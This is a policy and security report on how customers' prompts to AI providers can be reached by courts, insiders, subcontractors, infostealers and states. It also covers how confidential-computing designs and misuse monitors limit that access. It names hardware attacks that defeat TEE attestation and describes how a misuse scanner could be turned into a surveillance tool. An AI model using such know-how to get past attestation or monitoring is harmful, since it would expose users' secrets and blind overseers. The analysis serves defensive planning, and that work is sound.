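A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles, but the order covered data from users who had no part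 in the dispute.

The order covered consumer chats, ChatGPT Team and ordinary API traffic, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists as exempt ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, its services for large organisations and universities, and API customers with zero data retention, because they had no stored prompts or answers to preserve.

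These exemptions were not equally secure. The Enterprise exemption depended on the judge, who clarified at a hearing two weeks after issuing the order that it did not cover Enterprise. Another judge might have decided differently, whereas an order to preserve existing records cannot recover text that a company never stored.

The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, but OpenAI kept some of the older data. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) notes that the retained data excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that an American user deleted in May would normally have disappeared by the end of June, but could still exist in October. OpenAI said that it stored the material separately and that only a small legal and security team could open it. A thief who got past those protections would have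 found months of chats that users believed were gone.

The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The court eventually ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million after removing or masking personal details, and OpenAI complied. OpenAI said that tight controls prevented the newspaper from copying data not directly relevant to the case, but every such production still gives more people access to the text.

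Investigators can also delay deletion without going to a judge. Under US law, they can ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other order, and can renew the request once. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. With a renewal, a log that OpenAI would otherwise delete after 30 days could last about six months longer.

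### What European storage and customer-held keys change

European concern about American providers predates chatbots. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because section 702 let US agencies collect too much and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge this in court. A new agreement followed in 2023, with a special review body for complaints. A lower EU court upheld the new agreement in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

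Part of the new agreement's credibility came from a US privacy oversight board, which lost its quorum in January 2025 after the Trump administration removed three members. This left Europeans with less independent evidence that agencies were following the rules, though it does not show that agencies broke them.

American companies often respond to such concerns by offering to store data in Europe. OpenAI began offering this to eligible business customers in 2025. It also serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Under its policy, Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge, and other countries' authorities must generally use diplomatic channels or legal assistance treaties.

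These arrangements help if the foreign authority follows them. They also give the provider stronger grounds to object, since EU law restricts the transfer of personal data based only on a foreign court order. But if the American parent company controls the data in Ireland, a US court may decide that the CLOUD Act requires the company to produce it, and the company could then face conflicting orders in the US and Europe.

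In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Microsoft says it checks every demand and requires a warrant or its local equivalent for content. Unlike a Chinese company, it can realistically challenge an order it thinks is unlawful, but it cannot guarantee that it will win.

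Changing who runs the servers may protect customers more than moving the servers to another country. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, to be hosted in a cloud run by an SAP subsidiary. If no American company could reach the prompts, a US order to OpenAI would not produce them. The customer would need to know whether OpenAI's engineers or safety reviewers had any access, because even occasional access could expose some of the data to a US order.

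Providers also commonly offer encryption with keys that the customer holds. The provider then stores only encrypted text and must request the key from the customer's system to read it. If the customer withdraws the key, the stored text becomes unreadable, and a log of key requests may reveal unusual access. The keys protect only data encrypted with them, not separate logs such as those Google keeps for Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models.

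Messaging services can further limit what they are able to disclose. When a US grand jury demanded data from Signal in October 2026, the company could provide only an account's creation time and last connection date. It could not provide messages because only users' devices can decrypt them.

Customer-held keys can keep an agency from reading a tariff offer that an official sent last month, but not one the official is sending now, because an ordinary AI service must read each new prompt. Section 702 allows the government to direct a company to help with collection in real time. It is not publicly known whether the secret court has ever made an AI company copy prompts in this way, or change its systems to do so.

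## Systems built so that the provider cannot read the data

*OpenPcc* (2026) points out that a company controlling both the hardware and the software can read everything its models process, regardless of its security rules. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on text without decrypting it, would prevent this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) states that it is still too slow for large models.

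Several companies have therefore tried a more modest approach, making the prompt readable only inside a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. Apple and Google already do this for some features on their phones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer it to customers yet, although both have published research or given talks about it.

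### How a laptop can check a distant server

Suppose the trade official's laptop is about to send the tariff offer to such a server. When the server started, its security hardware computed a fingerprint, or hash, of each program the server loaded. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the program. The server also created a pair of encryption keys inside the sealed area. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the sealed area.

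The hardware puts the fingerprints and the public key into one document, called an attestation, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The laptop checks the signature to confirm that a genuine chip produced the attestation, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it encrypts the tariff offer with the public key and sends it. The machines that relay the offer cannot decrypt it. The server decrypts the offer inside the sealed area, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

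A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. Someone has to read the source code to see whether it copies prompts, then confirm that this code produces the program with that fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that anyone can repeat, so that the customer, the cloud company and the model's developer can each build the program and compare results. They also warn that if engineers find a flaw in an old version of a program but forget to take that version off the approved list, an attacker can start it, pass the check and exploit the flaw.

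The protection also has to cover the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's computation. Nvidia built support for such protection into its H100 chip. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that encrypting chats sent to an H100 added negligible delay with a model of 32 billion parameters. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle, at least on a single chip.

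### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers have used this method since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the device itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers built with Apple's own chips. A device sends a request only to servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log, and Apple cannot remove an entry from that log unnoticed. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

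The servers have no remote login and no general logging tool, so an administrator dealing with an outage has no ordinary way to see a prompt. The servers delete each request after answering it. When a server restarts, it discards the encryption keys for its storage, which makes anything left there unreadable. If the system works as described, Apple has no old prompts that a court could obtain or a thief could steal.

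Apple also tries to avoid learning who sent a request. An outside company runs a relay that hides the device's internet address from Apple, and that company can see the address but not the text. Each request carries a single-use credential that Apple has signed without seeing it, so Apple can tell that the sender is a legitimate user but not which one. The model a request needs is still visible to Apple's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. These measures alone don't stop someone watching the user's connection from using the size and timing of the traffic to guess the subject.

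Each device encrypts its request for only a few servers, which limits what a spy who controls one server can read. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each device picks 50 at random. A spy who controls one server will normally receive about one request in 10,000. If the spy can also copy all the encrypted traffic and feed it to that server, it could decrypt one request in 200. For an official who sent 100 requests, the chance that the spy could decrypt at least one would be 39 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). This design makes it hard to target a particular official, but the spy could still search the random sample of decrypted requests for the ministry's name and might find something useful.

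Apple has to record a program's fingerprint in the public log before devices will trust it, but may take up to 90 days to publish the program itself. A malicious version could run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, although the log would preserve evidence that it existed. Apple also supplies the device software that carries out these checks, so a government that could force Apple to change that software would not need to tamper with the servers.

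In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors and Google's security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple records all the Google hardware in the system in a ledger, and that it can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. It phased in the full protections during a preview that summer.

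### What Google and Anthropic designed, and what customers can buy

Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It supports Pixel phone features such as summaries in the Recorder app, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The phone encrypts its request to a protected front server, which passes it on to Google's own AI chips. The phone checks only the front server and relies on each machine to check the next.

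The main difference from Apple's system is that Google itself checks the servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google compares each server's software with an internal list and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. Phones communicate only with servers that have this key. Google publishes fingerprints of the programs, but at launch outsiders could not inspect the attestations. Google planned to allow this later.

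Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the overall design and selected components. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal who sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

In 2025 Anthropic published a design, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but did not promise a product. The post identifies two places where a prompt has to be readable: the API server, which prepares the prompt for the model, and the inference server, which runs the model. It explains how to protect the inference server but leaves the API server for later. On the inference server, a small sealed program called a loader decrypts the prompt and passes it to the accelerator. The loader runs only code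 that several engineers have reviewed.

A separate key server checks the loader's attestation before giving it decryption keys. Whoever controls the key server therefore decides which software can read prompts. If Anthropic runs it, customers still have to trust Anthropic. Anthropic says it is exploring key servers run by other parties, which would give customers a stronger guarantee.

| System | Where the prompt becomes readable | Who can check the software | Who can use it |
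|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | On attested servers | Anyone, using a public log and published programs | Owners of recent Apple devices |
| Google's Private AI Compute | On attested servers | Mainly Google and its auditors | Owners of recent Pixel phones, for some features |
| Anthropic's design | On the API server and in the loader | Not settled | No one yet |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | On attested servers | The customer, through a service run by Intel | Cohere's business customers |

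Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, is one of the few companies that sell attested inference to businesses. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains how customers can check a server before sending data. A smaller company, Tinfoil, offers attested inference for open models but not for GPT-5 or Claude. Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs on servers in the customer's own building, so Google does not receive the prompts.

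Customers who want OpenAI's or Anthropic's best hosted models therefore still depend mainly on contracts and settings such as zero data retention. In November 2025, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices. Since the model must still process the decrypted messages, the service would probably need something like a trusted execution environment.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

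A processor's main memory usually sits on separate chips, so a trusted execution environment encrypts the data it writes there. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this encryption. Each used a small circuit board, fitted between the processor and a memory module, to record or redirect the data passing through.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
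|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read protected data on Intel processors and got around AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and used forged attestations to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI accelerators |

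A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium developed the Battering RAM attack, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two. All three require physical access to a server. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fall outside their threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand.

That limit is reasonable for a company that mainly fears remote hackers or dishonest administrators, but less so for one that fears a state. An intelligence service can recruit a data centre technician, much as Saudi Arabia recruited employees at Twitter. It can also tamper with equipment before delivery. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the NSA had intercepted network equipment in transit and added surveillance implants. A government may also be able to order a data centre on its territory to admit its officers. On RAND's scale of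 attackers, a lone professional (OC2) could build the attack equipment, but getting it into a well-guarded data centre would probably take an insider or a state service (OC3 or OC4).

Stolen signing keys are especially dangerous because the attacker does not have to steal them from the victim's data centre. A state could buy a server of the same type, extract its key in a laboratory and use the key to forge an attestation, so that an unprotected computer passes the check made by the official's laptop. The state would still have to divert the official's requests to that computer. This is difficult for an outsider but easy for the company that routes the traffic, so a government with legal power over that company could order it to divert them.

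Apple's ledger for Google's data centres should make this harder, because a server bought elsewhere would not be on the list. Requiring two independent manufacturers should also help, because one stolen key would not be enough. But Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so the arrangement protects better against a foreign hacker than against the US government, which could try to compel all four. There is no public sign that it has tried, and it is unclear whether the law would allow it.

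Apple includes attackers with physical access in its threat model. It photographs the components of its servers in high resolution, seals the machines and checks them again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer present. Google mainly relies on guarding its buildings and encrypting memory. Anthropic's design leaves physical security to its cloud providers.

The three attacks do not show that spies can read data on every sealed server. The researchers did not test Apple's chips. AI accelerators usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to tap, and TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's protection by attacking the ordinary processor beside the accelerator. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen AI prompts this way. For now, sealed servers greatly reduce the number of people who can read a prompt, but customers still have to trust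 the chip makers and whoever guards the machines. A purely mathematical proof of which model produced an answer would reduce this dependence, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that producing one slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

### Catching misuse without reading prompts

If a provider cannot read its customers' prompts, it has trouble noticing that a customer is a hacker. Software can check each prompt inside the sealed area, and Anthropic has suggested that its loader might refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier approves the request. But some misuse is visible only across several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software one day and asks the next day which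 activities the company's security tools would detect.

Connecting the two questions requires a record of both and a way to tell that they came from the same user. Apple's design provides neither, so a frontier company that adopted it unchanged could block individual requests but would find it hard to recognise a campaign or ban the person behind it.

OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, the pattern-finding software it previewed in August. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* reports that the rollout began on September 22, 2026. OpenAI says the software reports the type and severity of activity it finds but does not show staff the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal or help an investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does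 not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

Anthropic's counterpart is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can separately choose their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. This suggests that people may still review some of the text if a customer doesn't choose fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

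Both arrangements limit what company staff can read, which is a weaker promise than Apple's. The model still has to process the text on the company's or its cloud provider's servers. If those servers are not sealed, an intruder could copy new prompts as they arrive, as the thieves did at the inference companies in Moore's canary token tests.

The companies would also learn less about the spies among their users. An alert containing only "surveillance, high severity" would not have revealed the design of Arman, the Iranian case-management system. It might have been enough to close the Iranian accounts, but Anthropic would have had much less to tell the people under surveillance or their governments. A foreign service would also have had less to steal.

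The scanning software could become a tool for espionage. An intruder who added "tariff negotiations" to the list of risks would receive an alert for each account that discussed them, without reading any prompts. A government might order the company to make a similar change. Running the scanner in a trusted execution environment and publishing its code would let outsiders spot such a change, but the published code would also show hackers how to avoid detection.

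In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a company wants to change its classifier quickly when attackers find a way around it, but customers can trust an attestation only if someone has had time to inspect the new version.

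### Facilities meant to withstand the strongest states

Two projects published in 2026 aim for SL5, the RAND security level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The first comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what a company would need. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

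The draft standard calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. Its computers would be in windowless rooms shielded against radio leaks, with at least two authorised people required to be present whenever anyone was inside. Systems that handle model weights would be in an even more restricted part of the network, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a company whose AI does its own AI research, not for one that sells answers to the public. It covers the models' inputs and outputs because an attacker could use inputs to sabotage a model and outputs to copy it. Protecting customers' secrets is not its main concern, and an ordinary API customer could not reach a model on a disconnected network.

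The standard's speed limit protects weights much better than prompts. To make a thief spend a full year copying one terabyte of weights, a company would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes a second. At three kilobytes a page, the same link could carry ten pages of text a second, or roughly 900,000 a day, so the limit would do almost nothing to protect the tariff offer.

Customers could benefit more from the hardware the draft calls for, which is accelerators that protect data even if someone attacks them physically or takes over the computer around them. Today's chips do not meet this requirement. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, the accelerator's memory isolation still depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment, which TEE.fail attacked. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so AI companies would have to ask for them now. If the features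 became standard, they could also protect prompts in ordinary data centres.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more directly relevant to customers because it proposes facilities for running finished models and includes inference data in what they would protect. The facilities would use data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. One link could bring questions in and another could take answers out, so an intruder who got in through the first could not send anything back through it.

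RAND also wants engineers to prove mathematically that the most important components do what their specifications say. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones tried in testing. It would not reveal mistakes in the specification, however, or protect the prompt and answer on the official's laptop, which is outside the facility.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facilities unsuitable for general use. An AI agent could not freely search the web or work in a customer's cloud account, and each new model or repair would need careful checks first. RAND therefore recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

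RAND believes companies or governments could use proven technology to build systems today that keep the provider from reading the data. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of model weights, seems less optimistic. He writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. But he is also considering sites large enough to train models, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends starting with small pilot facilities that only run models and could handle sensitive government work.

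Such a pilot might suit a US defence agency that could accept older models and slower updates. A European trade ministry would have the further problem that, although a facility in the United States could protect the ministry's tariff offer from Russian or Chinese spies, the US government would still have legal power over the company and might own the building.

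## Which data and which attackers matter most

Most known thefts of AI data required far less capability than the state operations that SL5 facilities are meant to withstand. The capability an attacker needs depends mainly on the route, which also affects what the attacker can reach and who might notice.

### Five routes to the data

| Route | Attacker grade needed | Data reached | Bulk or targeted | Who could detect it | Does zero retention help? | Does encryption help? |
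|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys at the vendor | OC1 if someone left the key in public, OC4 if it was well guarded | Whatever the key opens, often saved chats and files | Either | The vendor, or a customer with access logs | Yes, for past requests | Little, because the system decrypts for anyone with a valid key |
| Insiders | OC3 | Whatever the job allows, including flagged prompts, account records and misuse files | Mostly targeted | The vendor, if someone checks the access logs | Partly; flagged text and account records may remain | Sealed servers shut out most staff |
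| Subcontractors and resellers | OC1 to OC3 | Prompts, agent contexts, account and billing records | Mostly bulk | Outsiders who plant canary tokens, if the thief uses them | Only for stored text, and only if every company honours it | Only if the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a sealed server |
| Traffic observation | OC2 on a hotel's Wi-Fi, OC4 on a foreign country's main networks | Metadata and the likely subject | Mostly bulk | Almost nobody | No | Not by itself; padding and batching make it harder |
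| Legal compulsion | Legal power over the company rather than skill | Anything the company can read | Targeted under section 702; unknown in China | The company, which often may not tell the customer | Yes, for past text but not for account records | For stored text, if only the customer holds the keys |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. People have stolen AI prompts through subcontractors and resellers, but the insider row relies mainly on the Twitter case, the traffic row on laboratory tests, and the legal row on statutes and a few published counts.

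An attacker needs little skill to steal a credential that someone has published. In November 2026 the inference company Together AI disclosed that one of its AI coding agents had put a credential into public code. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the credential opened a private store of customers' prompts that the company had collected for software testing. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the prompts and then tried secrets found in them. Five of the credentials in the prompts were researchers' decoys.

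*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier study of model weights to AI companies' research secrets. Experts consulted for the study judged that even amateurs (OC1) could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems or use social engineering. Research secrets are a better comparison for customers' text than weights are, because secrets and customers' text can both fit on a page and exist in many places at once.

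The insider row covers other people besides abuse reviewers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, saw leaked internal documents and real prompts, so some users' text had already reached a journalist, presumably through someone with authorised access. An intelligence service could approach the same kind of person.

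Sealed servers protect data better against administrators than against hackers. NEAR AI sells inference on such servers. On November 8, 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, and could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in software inside the sealed area. A customer's attestation check would presumably have passed, because the server was running the approved program. The intruder also took account details for about 100 users, and chat histories and logs from 18 agents that ran outside the sealed environment.

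Zero data retention works best against someone who seeks data after a request has been processed, such as the publishers who demanded OpenAI's logs. It gave much less protection against the thieves in Moore's canary token tests. In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried the zero retention flag, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

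### What a state adds

None of the known thefts of AI prompts required a state's resources. Criminals broke into inference companies, resellers logged what customers sent them, and the intruder at Together AI used a published credential. A customer who worries only about OC4 groups would overlook all of these thefts.

More capable attackers are mainly better at choosing whose data to read and at staying hidden. Moore's thieves revealed themselves by trying the stolen keys. Storm-0558 opened only a small fraction of the mailboxes it could have reached and kept its access to some for weeks. An attacker would probably still need to be at OC4 to read one ministry's chats at a well-defended vendor for months without anyone noticing.

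The public record probably overstates the criminals' share, because canary tokens miss thieves who only read. A crude method does not rule out a state either. Anthropic wrote in its September report that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, since AI now helps with every stage from reconnaissance to data processing. RAND set the grades in the table in 2024, and they are more likely to be too high than too low, because a lone professional with a strong model may now manage work that used to take a team.

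Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real operations also combine routes. An intelligence service could watch traffic to learn which vendor a ministry uses, then recruit someone at that vendor's support contractor.

### Ranking the data

The ranking below multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 5. Harm if read runs from a nuisance (1) to serious damage to a state or danger to people's lives (5). Ease of use runs from text that experts must dig through (1) to data a thief can use at once (5). Useful life is days (1), weeks (2), months (3), years (4) or decades (5). Multiplying works better than adding because one very low score should pull down the total. For example, a key that no longer works is worth almost nothing, even if it once gave access to a lot of data.

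| Data | Harm if read | Ease of use | Useful life | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files on suspected misuse | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Governments' prompts and files | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Agent contexts with working keys | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| Metadata in bulk | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Account and billing records | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Other customers' prompts and files | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning data | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

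The scores are judgements, and other people would choose somewhat different ones. Changing any single score by one point leaves misuse files in first place but can swap second and third or reorder the bottom four.

**Files on suspected misuse** come first because they are small, already sorted and about other spies. For example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts at Anthropic and matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The internal records behind this study would presumably show which techniques gave each account away. Clues about detection go out of date as hackers change their habits, but the name of an identified operator does not. Theft of these files would mostly harm governments and people under surveillance. An ordinary business has no such files, so its own ranking starts further down the list.

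**Governments' prompts and files** can do as much damage, but a thief has to find them among millions of others and work out what they mean. The tariff offer loses most of its value when the talks end. The official's questions about it stay useful longer because they reveal the ministry's worries and staff, which usually outlast one negotiation. Old government messages can also expose spies. American codebreakers worked on Soviet telegrams from the 1940s until 1980, and one sent in 1944 helped identify Klaus Fuchs in 1949 as a spy who had passed on atomic secrets.

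**Agent contexts with working keys** are the most useful data on the day of the theft because a key, unlike text, needs no interpretation. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write that software accounts and keys now outnumber human accounts in businesses by more than 80 to 1. They call such credentials a primary espionage route for the Chinese state groups Salt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon. In December 2024, the US Treasury told Congress that Chinese state hackers had obtained a key belonging to its remote support supplier, BeyondTrust, and used it to reach some staff workstations and unclassified documents.

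The ranking of agent contexts depends heavily on how quickly customers change their keys. If they do so within days, useful life drops to 1 and the score to 25, below most of the other classes. A forgotten key that works for years brings the score to 100, level with the misuse files. In 2023, Storm-0558 used a forgotten key that dated from 2016. Changing a key may also come too late, since Moore's thieves tried to create new users to keep their access. The thief can still read the source code taken from the same context after the key is changed. Mailboxes and other accounts that a user links to a chatbot also belong in this class if the thief gets the credentials for them.

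**Metadata** would score about 3 for a single record (1 × 1 × 3), which might show only that someone at a ministry used a model at nine in the evening. Millions of records together show which offices are working on the same problem and when one of them suddenly becomes busy. Metadata also makes other data easier to use. If it lets a thief pick out a government's prompts immediately, the prompts' ease of use rises from 3 to 4 and their score from 60 to 80.

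**Account and billing records** usually do little harm alone, because the thief still has to approach the people named in them. But they stay accurate for years, and some are far more harmful than the average. For an anonymous critic of the Saudi government, an email address could be the most dangerous item in the collection. With a harm score of 5, that record would score 80.

Most **prompts and files from other customers** would not interest any intelligence service, but the theft of a defence supplier's design work or a dissident's private chats could be as damaging as the theft of a ministry's prompts. **Fine-tuning data** is better organised, because customers arrange it as examples for the model, but it mostly shows how an organisation does routine work. A ministry that fine-tuned a model on its own cables should consider them as sensitive as its prompts.

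### Would a service rather attack the customer or steal the model?

The main objection to this is that an AI company is an indirect source of a customer's secrets. A hacker inside the network of a customer such as a trade ministry would find the final tariff offer, the minister's emails, and papers that nobody had shown to a chatbot. An intelligence service able to break into a frontier AI company might also prefer the model weights to customer data.

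Whether it is better to attack customers directly or through their AI vendor depends largely on the number of targets. Suppose an operation against the vendor costs *V*, one against a customer costs *c*, and the vendor's data on that customer is worth a share *s* of what a direct attack would yield. The vendor is the better target when the number of customers of interest exceeds *V* / (*c* × *s*). In the table below, *c* for poorly defended customers is based on i-Soon's prices of $10,000 to $75,000 an inbox, and *V* is $10 million, RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation.

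| Operation needed against each customer | Break-even number of customers if *s* = 1 | If *s* = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| An inbox at i-Soon's prices | 133 to 1,000 | 667 to 5,000 |
| OC3, $1 million | 10 | 50 |
| OC4, $10 million | 1 | 5 |

These figures are illustrative. States that already have the tools pay less, but that applies to attacks on both customers and vendors, and only the ratio matters. The objection holds when the target is one well-known ministry with weak defences, but not when the service wants information on many customers, or on a few that are very hard to break into. It is weakest for attacks on subcontractors. If a $1 million operation there yields the same prompts, every number in the table falls tenfold, and even a single well-defended customer could justify the attempt.

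States' known choices fit this pattern fairly well. TA419 wanted the mail of fewer than ten AI policy experts, so it emailed them. In 2020, Russian intelligence hackers who wanted access to many organisations hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company. About 18,000 customers received it, and the hackers went on to compromise about 100 companies and nine US agencies. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI suppliers create the same shared exposure among otherwise independent organisations. These cases show that states use both methods, but a handful of famous cases can't show how often they choose each one.

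No single customer has the vendor's misuse files or metadata on other customers, so an intelligence service that wants this data has to take it from the vendor or one of its suppliers.

Stealing the weights would let a state run the model itself but would not reveal the tariff offer. A state might still need the same hackers for both thefts, and if it had few skilled teams and mainly wanted to catch up in AI, it would probably choose the weights. Google's September report of growing state interest in AI research and models gives this part of the objection some support.

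The leading states have less need to choose between stealing weights and stealing customer data. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, each can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of top-priority operations. Stealing well-guarded weights might require an OC5 operation, but most routes to customer data would not. An inference server also holds both the weights and the prompts, so an intruder who could not get terabytes of weights out unnoticed might still steal the prompts.

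## How a customer can estimate and reduce the remaining risk

Residual risk is what remains after a customer and its AI vendor have both done what they can. The customer cannot repair the vendor's servers or vet the vendor's staff, and the vendor cannot keep malware off the customer's laptops. Nobody can calculate the residual risk exactly, because the chance of an undetected state intrusion is unknown. But a customer needs fewer facts to work out which of its own decisions would change the risk most.

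### Who controls what

| Matter | Vendor's part | Customer's part | What a contract can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to stored chats | Signing keys, staff permissions, access logs | Passwords, infected devices, accounts of people who have left | Whether the customer receives the access logs |
| Text of prompts | Storage, classifiers, human review | What staff and agents send | How long the vendor keeps the text and who may read it |
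| Other companies involved | Choice of subcontractors | Resellers, browser extensions, linked apps | Notice of new subcontractors, a ban on forwarding prompts |
| Break-ins | Detection and repair at the vendor | Replacing exposed keys | The deadline for a warning, compensation |

Compensation is the weakest of these contract terms because vendors commonly cap it at about a year's fees, and it can't restore the secrecy of a leaked document such as a tariff offer. A deadline for reporting breaches is more useful because a customer that learns of a breach early can still replace its keys. Anthropic promises to follow each customer's agreement when reporting breaches of the data it keeps for its most capable models, so the customer needs to know what its own agreement requires.

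### Stolen customer logins

Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords, session cookies and access keys from an infected computer. Criminals sell the stolen data as "logs", grouped by computer, and a buyer can use a valid session cookie to skip the login.

In September 2026 the security company SOCRadar published a study of more than a million infostealer records connected with AI services. The records contained over 80,000 company domains (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*). SOCRadar then examined 482 large companies from 36 countries and eight sectors (Fischer, 2026, *Hackers agora miram roubo de contas de IA para acessar dados sensíveis*) and found 5,434 records belonging to about 1,500 work email addresses. Of these companies, 295 (61 percent) appeared in logs from the previous 90 days, and 358 (74 percent) had lost logins or sessions for ChatGPT or other OpenAI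 services. SOCRadar attributes OpenAI's large share to how widely people use its services, often without their employer's knowledge, and not to a proven weakness in ChatGPT.

An employee may have used a work account on an infected home computer, so these figures do not mean that hackers entered 80,000 company networks. SOCRadar selected 482 large companies, so the percentages do not apply to businesses in general. The study also does not show how often buyers read the chats.

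Other counts measure different things, so together they don't show a trend. IBM reported about 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials in February, according to IT Brew (2026). The security company Outpost24 found credentials stolen by infostealers, for any kind of service, at 72 percent of the organisations it studied (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Infostealers Expose 72% of Organizations*).

On August 2, 2026, criminals gave away logs from 5,871 infected machines on the messaging service Telegram. Okta, which sells login systems, analysed the logs to see how many stolen sessions might still work. They held 561 Anthropic login tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. Some of those 164 may not have worked, because a vendor may cancel a session before its expiry date and Okta did not try to enter the accounts. Okta also found 24 working access keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and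 OpenRouter.

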